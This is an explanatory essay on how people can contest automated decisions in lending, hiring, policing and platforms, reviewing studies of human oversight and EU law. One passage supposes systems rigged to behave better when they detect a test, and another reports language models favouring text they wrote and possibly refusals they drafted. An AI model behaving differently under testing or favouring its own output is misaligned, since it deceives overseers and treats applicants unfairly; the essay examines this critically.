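The second is disagreement among the equally good models the bank could have chosen. Suppose it trains 100 of them, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. If refusal is correct, 40 models are wrong about her, and if approval is correct, 60 are, so a model picked at random had at least a 40% chance of being wrong. That is a strong reason to review her case but a weaker reason to give her the loan, since the disagreement doesn't show which answer is right and most of the models still refuse her.

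Finally, people can offer facts that the model did not use, such as the applicant's contract for a new job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice the bank has no model that includes the contract, so a person has to judge how much it matters.

### What happened in 168 legal cases

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that researchers have concentrated on explanations and neglected the other ways in which a challenge can fail. Stewart lists five:

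1. *Opacity:* an employer rejects an applicant and gives no reason.
2. *Explanation without evidence:* a lender blames "insufficient credit history", but the applicant can't check the assessment.
3. *Evidence without a forum:* a platform records when it removed a post but offers no appeal.
4. *A forum without standards:* reviewers hear appeals but can decide them however they like.
5. *Standards without remedies:* a credit bureau admits an error and leaves it on the record.

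To study the second failure, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025 in 19 countries, on subjects including hiring, housing, welfare and policing. For each case, Stewart recorded how much evidence about the system the challengers obtained and whether they succeeded.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
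| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Six challenges failed despite full access, and Stewart attributes all six failures to Section 230, an American law that shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Evidence doesn't help if the law doesn't recognise the claim. The one success without access came in California in 2021, when public outcry led the state to reverse mass lockouts from its benefits system.

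Detailed explanations made almost no difference to whether challenges succeeded. Among challengers with access to evidence, the success rate was 94% both with and without a detailed explanation. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access to the evidence lost.

Stewart concedes that the large gap between 93% and 9% doesn't show that access causes claimants to win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, claimants drop cases when the evidence reveals nothing wrong, and judges may be more willing to grant access when a claim already looks strong. Only 11 of the resolved cases had no access. Settlements of $50,000 or more count as successes, although a defendant may settle for reasons unrelated to the merits. Stewart also did all the coding, and gave 47 of 50 cases the same access rating when recoding them two weeks later. This shows that Stewart was consistent, but another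 researcher might have rated the cases differently.

The way Stewart defined access also makes a strong result more likely. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims remained general. People with specific claims tend to have better cases, regardless of how they arrived at those claims. In some cases the access was itself the success, as when a New Jersey court ordered the disclosure of a DNA program's source code. In others, nobody was contesting a decision about themselves. For example, Stewart counted as a success a regulator's settlement with the company DoNotPay over its false claims about a "robot lawyer".

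Stewart's figures are not entirely consistent. The main results include 11 resolved cases without access, but the comparison of explanations includes 13. The appendix marks 38 cases as having no access, instead of 28. Of those 38, 14 are resolved, with one success. The appendix also marks three cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as having no access, while the text presents them as failures despite access. These discrepancies don't change the overall pattern.

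A more serious inconsistency is that Stewart reports lack of access to evidence as the main obstacle in 126 of the 168 cases, yet also reports that challengers had at least some access in 140. Challengers had no access in 28 cases and partial access in 88, which makes only 116, so at least ten of the 126 must be cases with full access. Perhaps Stewart meant that these challengers lacked evidence at first and won it in court, but Stewart never reconciles the two figures. The 126 is therefore a poor guide to how often missing evidence stops people.

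The most relevant comparison for ordinary people is among challengers who represented themselves or had only private lawyers. Of these, 17 of the 23 with access succeeded, compared with 1 of the 9 without it. The numbers are small, but they exclude government agencies, which had access in all 34 of their resolved cases.

### A right to test the system

An applicant who suspects that a model treated her unfairly can test it by scoring her file twice with one detail changed, but only if someone lets her run the model. A loan officer can't repeat a decision this way, because he will remember the first application. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, point out that an algorithm's outputs are reproducible and that researchers can measure its biases under controlled conditions, whereas it is nearly impossible to isolate the cause of a disparity in a human gatekeeper's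 "holistic judgment".

Stewart proposes giving a person who receives an adverse decision the right to test the system that made it. Within 30 days, she could ask to use a test version, submit up to 50 altered files, and see the score, its margin of uncertainty and her ranking for each. She would not see the code or the training data. The organisation would have to use the version of the model that made the decision, and if it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour her. Huang and Grote and Freiesleben and colleagues also suggest limited querying, which avoids the problem of organisations picking convenient explanations.

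In Stewart's invented example, Maria is 58 and applies for a senior engineering job. The screening software scores her at 0.42, and she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. Changing her name instead raises it to 0.58. Results like these would give her grounds for an appeal, and the employer would then have to explain why such changes should matter. A shift of more than 15 percentile points would also be grounds for an appeal, though Stewart offers that figure only as a starting point.

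Deciding which changes should not affect the result is harder than running the tests. Maria's score also rises, to 0.69, when she replaces two older programming technologies on her CV with newer ones. Stewart treats this as a change of terminology, but an employer might reasonably care which ones she can use. Stewart accepts that people will dispute such cases and leaves them to whoever hears the appeal.

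A test would show the loan applicant that she was refused because of the missed payment. She would still have to see her file to know that the payment was listed there, and to prove that it wasn't hers. Her own tests also couldn't show harm to a whole group. Stewart discusses a real tenant-screening case, *Louis v. SafeRent*, in which the software penalised past evictions without checking whether they were retaliatory. A tenant could discover that by testing a few altered files, but would need data about many tenants to show that the practice harmed Black applicants in particular.

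Stewart expects testing to add a single-digit percentage to the cost of running a system. He bases the estimate on the roughly $5 to $10 that companies spend on each credit report dispute, and assumes that similarly few people would use the right. But answering a complaint about a record is simpler than keeping every old version of a model in working order, so the true cost could be much higher.

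Applicants might use the tests to learn how to trick the system. If there are 1,024 possible income levels, finding the exact one at which a decision flips takes about ten queries, because each query can rule out half of the remaining levels. Fifty queries would locate perhaps five such points, far too few to map a complex model, but 100 people working together would have 5,000 queries. Stewart would look for suspicious patterns and limit each person to ten queries a month across all applications. The standard tests for discrimination take 10 to 15 queries, so that limit would barely cover them. For fraud detection, where cheating is the main worry, only licensed representatives could run tests.

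Companies could cheat as well, by programming a system to behave better when it detects a test, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests with unusual inputs. That seems necessary, since an applicant reassured by a rigged test would be worse off than one who couldn't test at all.

### Checking what actually happened

Some disputes are about what a system did with a person's actual file, which a test on a different file does not show. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes that organisations write a "compliance contract" in advance, setting out the rules a system must obey in a precise formal language. When somebody contests a decision, a reviewer uses the contract, the stored inputs and the software version that made the decision to check whether it broke a rule.

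Lufthansa's pricing software raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. The airline told the German competition authority that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The authority replied that this made no difference, but cleared Lufthansa because the cheaper seats had sold out and fares within each price tier were comparable to earlier years. Lawyers and programmers could turn those conditions into two rules. The software must sell out each cheaper tier before opening a more expensive one, and it must keep each tier's price within 30% of its average for the same route and day over the previous five years. To check later whether the software followed these rules, a reviewer would need records of when each tier sold out and what every seat cost.

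A bank's contract might require it to ignore postcodes and missed payments more than six years old. An ombudsman could then check a refusal without the applicant having to guess what went wrong, which is an advantage over testing. This approach is harder to apply to rules that are difficult to word exactly. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their method to work best where regulation is clear and depends little on the outside world, and a duty to treat customers fairly meets neither condition. A lender that drafts its own contract may also choose rules it can't break, so the researchers want regulators to approve the contract where possible.

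A person's ability to challenge an automated decision depends on someone keeping the records. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a challenge to Chinook, a tool that displays visa applications to Canadian immigration officers. The department deleted the tool's spreadsheets daily. It also maintained that Chinook only presented information and that officers made the decisions, and the court accepted that the officer's notes were irrelevant.

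### What public defenders run into

Criminal defendants in the United States have rights that a person refused a loan does not, including a lawyer at public expense and rules that let the defence challenge evidence. In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in or with public defenders' offices about how they scrutinise software such as facial recognition, gunshot detectors and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. Even with those rights in place, the interviewees had trouble at nearly every step.

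Defense lawyers often didn't know that software was involved. Police might report that a witness had picked the defendant out of a set of photographs without mentioning that the photograph was included because of a facial recognition match. When defense lawyers did find out, police could describe the match as an investigative lead. The hearings at which lawyers challenge unreliable evidence cover only what prosecutors present at trial, so the software was not examined even though it had led to the arrest.

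Few records were available. One participant asked a company for its software bug reports and learned that it had none. Another said that police had to keep only a screenshot of the first eight of about 200 facial recognition matches. DNA laboratories typically ran their software using the prosecution's theory of who had contributed to the sample. Defenders could ask for another run using a different theory, such as that the defendant's brother was a contributor, but some laboratories told prosecutors about these requests, which revealed the defence's strategy.

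Defenders who got information still needed an expert to interpret it. Many experts worked for the software companies or the government, and the independent ones were overworked. Several participants thought judges trusted the police too readily and that jurors put too much faith in machines. When a DNA program reported, for example, that the evidence was 800 octillion times more likely if the defendant had contributed to the sample, jurors took the result as certain.

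When defenders came close to exposing a problem, prosecutors or companies sometimes withdrew the evidence or offered a better plea deal. A lawyer has to accept what is best for the client, so the software went unexamined and could be used against the next defendant. Stewart's figures would probably include some outcomes like these as successes.

Jin and Salehi didn't interview judges, prosecutors or developers, who might describe the same events differently, and more than half of their participants had worked on cases in the Northeast. But the obstacles participants described are consistent with one another, and several would keep people from using a right to test a system or see its logs. For example, a person can't request a test of a system she doesn't know about.

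### Trade secrets

Vendors often refuse access to their code or data, claiming it is a trade secret. Cen and colleagues looked at all 24 proceedings in which defendants contested access to the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA program, and found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21.

In *Chubbs*, a California court reasoned in 2015 that the defence expert already understood TrueAllele's method from patents and published articles. A New Jersey court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett* in 2021. The defence there could point to a similar program called FST, whose code left out some of the DNA data. This omission was undocumented and turned out to exaggerate the likelihood of guilt. The New Jersey judges also noticed that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven studies supporting it.

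Lawyers knew about FST's flaw only because another court had already forced its disclosure. Cen and colleagues call the usual situation a Catch-22, in which a person needs the evidence to justify her request for it. They argue that judges should consider partial access instead of treating access as all or nothing. If a vendor won't hand over its code, it might provide design documents, internal test results or supervised use of the system, and a judge could ask whether some combination of these would let the challenger prove the point in dispute. They propose a test for judges based on the existing legal ideas of relevance, proportionality and necessity.

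This is a persuasive answer to most claims of secrecy, because a defendant or a borrower rarely wants to build a rival product. But the terms of access matter. One of Jin and Salehi's participants described confidentiality agreements that, read strictly, would have stopped an expert from telling the court about a fault without the company's permission. When newspapers sued OpenAI over copyright, it gave them two virtual machines to search its training data. The results stored on one were then deleted, and each side blamed the other. A court should therefore write the confidentiality terms itself and ensure that the challenger controls her own results.

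Evidence that substitutes for access to a system's workings has to suit the person's claim. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided that a defendant could adequately challenge his COMPAS risk score by checking his answers and criminal record and reading earlier studies of the software. The court also required future reports to warn judges that nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. Loomis could correct a wrong answer, but he had no way to find out whether the score was accurate for people like him.

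Freiesleben and colleagues conclude, more strictly, that decision-makers who can't support a proper challenge perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. A government choosing a new system can act on that by refusing to buy from vendors who insist on secrecy. If a system is already in use, a judge can get some of the same effect by excluding its output unless the vendor allows an independent examination.

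## Does human review correct automated decisions?

Evidence helps a person only if somebody acts on it. Most routes for contesting an automated decision end with an employee or official reviewing the case, and laws often require organisations to provide this review.

A human reviewer can uphold a wrong decision or overturn a right one. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 loan applicants, 100 of them wrongly.

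| Reviewer | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with the software | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overturns 60% of wrong refusals and 5% of right ones | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| Overturns 60% of wrong refusals and 10% of right ones | 60 | 90 | 130 |

The last reviewer helps as many wrongly refused applicants as the reviewer above, but leaves the bank with more errors than the software made. Applicants may not mind, because a mistaken approval mostly hurts the bank. Still, we can't judge a reviewer by how many decisions she overturns, since the last reviewer overturns the most.

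### Why reviewers miss errors

The simplest reason human review misses errors is lack of time. When a company sues someone over a debt and that person doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. In Los Angeles, court staff spend about four minutes on each request, checking a file that averages 55 pages against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 requests that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have ruled out a judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, and 10% claimed too much money. No software had decided these cases, but a bank employee with four minutes to re-examine an automated refusal would have the same problem. Facebook's moderators have had even less time, between 30 and 150 seconds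 per post, according to Lévesque's *Analog Privilege*.

Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to the software, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The risk is greater if she sees the output before she reads the file. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people working without AI chose job candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. After seeing recommendations from a racially biased AI, they picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. A bank might therefore get better reviews by having staff write down their own view of a file before they see the score.

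Other reviewers notice an error and don't correct it. A loan officer may have no power to approve anyone who scores below 0.80. Even if she has that power, the safest course for her is to follow the score, whether or not it is right. If she approves an applicant who then defaults, her manager can ask why she departed from the score, but nobody will discover a refusal that she wrongly upheld.

Pressure to follow an algorithm doesn't always stop people from correcting it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes research on a child welfare hotline whose staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a risk score. They were still less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. But the paper also cites an experiment with the opposite result, in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

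### Green's critique and the experiments since

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies. Green argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require, and that the promise of oversight helps governments justify using faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies to show that an algorithm was appropriate and that their form of oversight worked before adopting either.

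*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen. People who saw an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than people who didn't, but worse ones than the algorithm alone. If that result held generally, an organisation that wanted accuracy would have little reason to let people overrule the software.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* tested whether reviewers catch discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission recruited 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional chose between two applicants for a loan or a job, twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended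 on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

A study compared three groups of professionals. The first worked alone, the second saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third saw grades from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate, but the warning had little effect. The third group gave their AI's grades as much weight as the second group gave the fair AI's. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

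The professionals ignored much of the AI's advice, but their choices still reflected some of its prejudice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they saw their job as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override an AI.

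EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. Both support Green's first claim, at least for reviewers who receive a recommendation and are allowed to disagree with it.

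Experienced staff doing their normal work may be harder to sway. Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. For each application, they randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw. Showing the higher of two differing scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

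Lee and colleagues conclude that arbitrary differences between the models hardly affected decisions. But the data are compatible with a larger effect, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 1.1. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a rise of 1.1 points would have improved their chances by more than a quarter. The university never used the scores as cutoffs, and its officers also read essays and recommendation letters, so the result may not apply to a bank officer who sees a score of 0.73 beside a threshold of 0.80. The experiment also can't establish whether the officers corrected any errors, because there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit.

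Reviewers who depart from an algorithm's score don't always help the person concerned, so the value of a right to human review depends on who the reviewer is. Lee and colleagues review earlier research on staff who screened reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. By using their own judgement, the staff kept the gap in investigations between Black and white children to 9%, when following the algorithm alone would have made it 20%. In Kentucky, judges who overrode the recommended bail terms were more likely to impose harsher ones on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants. *Man and machine* reports that in a 2025 study only some judges outperformed the algorithm.

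*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of the controlled evidence on oversight comes from artificial checking tasks. Professionals choosing between strangers on a screen, for example, don't have to meet the people they refuse and can't phone anyone about a missing document.

### What people want from a review

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and three co-authors had people choose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. They also thought human review with participation was the fairest, partly because they expected it to give them the best chance of a favourable outcome.

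Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios reported in 2020 that, in an online experiment about Facebook's moderation decisions, none of the appeal designs they tried made people see the decisions as fairer or more accountable than having no appeal did. Many people used their appeals to object to automated moderation itself or to its inconsistency, which an appeal against one decision could hardly address.

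For loan decisions, by contrast, Yurrita Semperena (2025) found in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* that explanations and the chance to appeal made people rate the procedure or the information they received as fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect. A later study found that human involvement did make decisions seem fairer. Who the human decision-makers were, what type of model they used and where the data came from also mattered. Just telling people that a human is involved may be too vague to reassure them.

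All three groups of researchers measured opinions, and none measured whether reviewers corrected errors. People may approve of a review process that corrects few errors. Suppose staff at one bank phone every refused applicant, listen patiently and then confirm every refusal, while another bank sends a form letter after a silent check that reverses 60% of its wrong refusals. Applicants might well prefer the first bank, since they can judge how staff treated them but can't see the error rate. A bank that evaluated its reviewers only by customer satisfaction could therefore improve its satisfaction scores without correcting any wrong refusals.

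### Who takes the blame

When a review fails, the organisation may blame the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who has little control over an automated system but can take the blame when it fails. Blaming the operator protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

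A loan officer who signs 100 refusals a day could easily end up in that position. The bank can tell a regulator that a trained employee made every final decision, as the Canadian immigration department did when applicants challenged Chinook. If the refusals turn out to be discriminatory, her signature is on each one. But she didn't choose the model or the threshold, and the bank set her workload.

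*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) extends the concern to the people affected by decisions. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with less card debt, it may look as if she controlled the result. Lima and colleagues argue that such explanations can be misleading and leave people with no real power, so developers could use them to shift responsibility onto the applicant. They also worry that people will blame the system itself if it appears to give reasons, and they cite research in which people blamed AI for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. Their argument is mostly about what could happen, since they don't claim that explanations alone increase blame.

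It would be fairer to hold reviewers responsible only for errors they had the time, information and authority to correct. If a loan officer has four minutes to review a decision and can't change it, the bank should answer for what she misses. The EDPS similarly says that organisations must not use a human's presence to deflect accountability.

### Who gets a human reviewer

Careful human attention is expensive, and organisations tend to give it to people who can cause them trouble. Lévesque calls the ability to avoid AI and get personal treatment "analog privilege". Her clearest example is cross-check, a programme at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In 2020 it covered about 5.8 million accounts (less than 0.25% of users), including those of politicians and celebrities. When Meta's systems flagged a post from one of these accounts, it could go through up to four levels of human review.

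Meta's cross-check reviewers could also apply exceptions that ordinary users rarely got. They had a further reason to be lenient, because finding a violation meant passing the post up to more senior colleagues. Posts stayed up while they waited for review, whereas Meta usually removed an ordinary user's post at once. According to internal documents, up to 90% of the posts waiting for cross-check never reached a reviewer, so many stayed online by default. When the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted sexual images of someone without that person's consent, users viewed them more than 56 million times before Meta took them down.

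Meta's programme therefore gave its members the benefit of the doubt as well as more accurate decisions. A bank would do something similar if it let private-banking clients discuss a refusal with a manager and sent everyone else to a web form. The clients might be no more creditworthy than other applicants, but only they could tell a manager about a new job or explain that a missed payment was a former husband's.

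Lévesque accepts that automated systems can be fairer than the people they replace, so having a case decided by a machine isn't always a disadvantage. Making celebrities use the same hurried process as everyone else wouldn't help ordinary users. It would be better to assign reviewers according to the stakes and uncertainty of each decision, so that a family facing eviction gets a reviewer before a footballer does.

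### Could software review the decisions?

AI might help reviewers who are short of time, or even replace them. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court that assesses whether a file meets each legal requirement and highlights the passages that support its answer. They trained 66 law students to review debt cases and gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of them. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case.

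Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time. The biggest absolute gain was in checking when the debtor had last paid and whether the company had sued in time. The published accuracy rates imply roughly these counts for 204 reviews in each group:

| | Defects found, out of 32 | Sound cases rejected | Total errors |
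|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 29 | 42 | 45 |
| Students with the assistant | 31 | 23 | 24 |

The students had missed few defects without help, so the assistant mostly reduced their false alarms. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. On this requirement, the assistant was 87% accurate alone, and students working with it were 88% accurate. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. It ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, so newer models may do better.

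These results may not apply to software that decides appeals against another model's decisions. The court's assistant checks a debt buyer's claims, while software deciding an appeal against a bank's model would check other software, and the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 good borrowers apply, and the bank's model wrongly refuses 100 of them. A second model, used to decide appeals, would also refuse 100 of the 1,000. If the models err independently, both refuse only about 10 of the same people, and the second model approves the other 90 whom the bank's model refused. If the models learned from similar data and both refuse 80 of the same people, it approves only 20. The second model is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone can't show that it is a good reviewer.

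Language models may add another bias. Xu (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models evaluating CVs favour text they wrote. In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own CVs. Xu didn't study appeals, but a model reviewing one might similarly favour a refusal it had drafted. It might also favour an applicant whose appeal letter it had written over one who wrote her own.

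An independent AI reviewer would therefore need different training data from the first model, and preferably a different vendor. It should assess the file without access to the first result, and it must be able to use new evidence, such as the applicant's job contract. Someone outside the bank should choose the reviewer and test it on cases with known answers, because otherwise the bank could pick a model that confirms its refusals. Complaints about the 0.80 threshold itself would still have to go to a person with the authority to change it.

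### When human review has worked

The strongest evidence that people can improve on an algorithm comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in an American county with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years.

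Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although teams in both groups investigated about the same share of reports. The teams with the tool did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. They also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, whom teams without the tool had investigated at unusually high rates. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have alone, but they couldn't test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

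This result changes Green's account because it comes from hundreds of professionals making real decisions. The workers had information that the algorithm lacked, including the new allegation, and they understood what went into the score. They could disregard the score without having to explain why. They also discussed each case as a group, and larger teams improved equity more.

The Los Angeles research suggests that reviewers catch more errors when they have time and a clear list of things to check. In a random sample of about 90 requests for default judgment, six had defects that should have ruled out a judgment, and the court rejected none of them. Law students without the assistant, who had ten minutes and a checklist, rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. The difference is large, although the students knew they were in a study, so the comparison isn't clean. The assistant saved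 the most time when an answer was slow to find but quick to verify, such as a date somewhere in 55 pages. It would probably help less with judging whether an applicant is reliable.

Social workers choosing whom to investigate and students checking debt claims were deciding cases for the first time. A reviewer hearing an appeal has to overturn a decision made by a colleague or by her employer's software, which may be harder. A bank can test its own reviewers by adding some refusals it knows to be wrong and some it knows to be right to their normal caseload, then counting how many of each they overturn.

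## What rights to contest automated decisions exist in law?

A bank can choose whether to test its reviewers, but whether it must offer a refused applicant any review depends on where she lives and often on how much of the decision was automated. As of December 2026, the European Union provides the broadest rights, although it has postponed some of them. In the United States, new rules in California and Colorado take effect on 1 January 2027. Under nearly all of these laws, a challenge is first heard by someone who works for the organisation that made the decision.

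### The European Union's general right

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes alone and that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

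Because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made "solely" by software, a credit agency could say that it had only supplied a score, and a lender that its staff had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a German applicant based on information from SCHUFA, a large credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how scoring worked, but kept the weights secret. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny making any decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

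This is a sensible answer to the problem of many hands, because it puts the duty on the party that has the information. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so a regulator can act before a customer complains. But national courts still have to decide what counts as drawing strongly on a score, and a lender that gives real weight to other evidence may fall outside the article.

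The Court ruled on explanations in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court ruled that the customer should learn, in understandable terms, how the company that ran the check had used the customer's data to reach its result. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

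A bank might rely on that suggestion to give our applicant advice about her card debt without mentioning the missed payment wrongly attributed to her. She could object, with good reason, that the Court also held that the explanation must help people use their right to contest. Article 15 separately entitles her to a copy of the data the bank holds about her, which should include the missed payment.

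Companies can't defeat a request just by claiming a trade secret. They have to give the disputed material to a data protection authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see. The American defendants who sought TrueAllele's source code would probably have welcomed that procedure, although it can leave the challenger unable to see evidence that the judge has seen.

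### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. One part would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. A decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would end what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions.

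The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, also seem to have had doubts. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October, and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported the next day that talks with the European Parliament would follow. This part of the omnibus is not yet law, so it has not changed Article 22.

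Amendments to the EU's AI Act have postponed the duties it imposes on "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III. These include software that assesses creditworthiness, screens job applicants or determines eligibility for public benefits. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to datenrecht.ch (2026), a Swiss legal site, Parliament approved the postponement on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, moving the start date for these systems to 2 December 2027. AKOS (2026), Slovenia's communications regulator, reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

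The delay leaves it unclear whether Article 86 can be used yet. The article entitles a person subject to a decision based on a high-risk system to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is outside the chapter that contains the postponed duties, so the applicant could argue that she can already use it. The bank could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, and those rules are in the postponed chapter. Until a court decides, she would do better to rely on the GDPR where she can.

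Article 86 of the EU AI Act will matter most when a human makes the final decision but relies on software, because Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply then. But Article 86 doesn't give anyone a right to a review, and it applies only where other EU law provides no right to an equivalent explanation.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a more useful right that doesn't depend on the AI Act. A lender must offer human intervention whenever its credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The applicant can ask for an explanation, give her point of view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the refusal. This right applies even if a loan officer took part in the original decision, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee sign every refusal.

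### Complaints about platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user its reasons. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform may not decide complaints by software alone. If the complaint shows the decision was unjustified, the platform must reverse it promptly. The smallest companies are exempt.

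A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an out-of-court settlement body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide and can charge users no more than a nominal fee. But its decisions don't bind the platform, so a user who wins may still have to go to court.

The European Commission has published figures for both stages. In roughly the Act's first two years, users challenged 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them (about 30%). In the first half of 2025, the settlement bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

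The higher rate may only reflect stronger cases, so the difference in volume is more informative. If users made about 40 million internal complaints every six months, the outside bodies received roughly one dispute for every 22,000 of them, which means almost all complaints end with the platform's own review. The two figures cover different platforms and periods, but this hardly matters given the size of the gap.

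### Decisions about platform workers

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives people who work through apps, including the self-employed, the most demanding right of review in EU law. The apps assign their tasks, set their pay and can cut off their access. About 43 million people in the EU work this way (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

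A courier can ask for an explanation of any significant decision that an automated system made or supported. If the platform suspends her account or withholds her pay, it must give her written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Only a human may suspend or close an account. She can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a reasoned written reply. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that isn't possible, compensate her.

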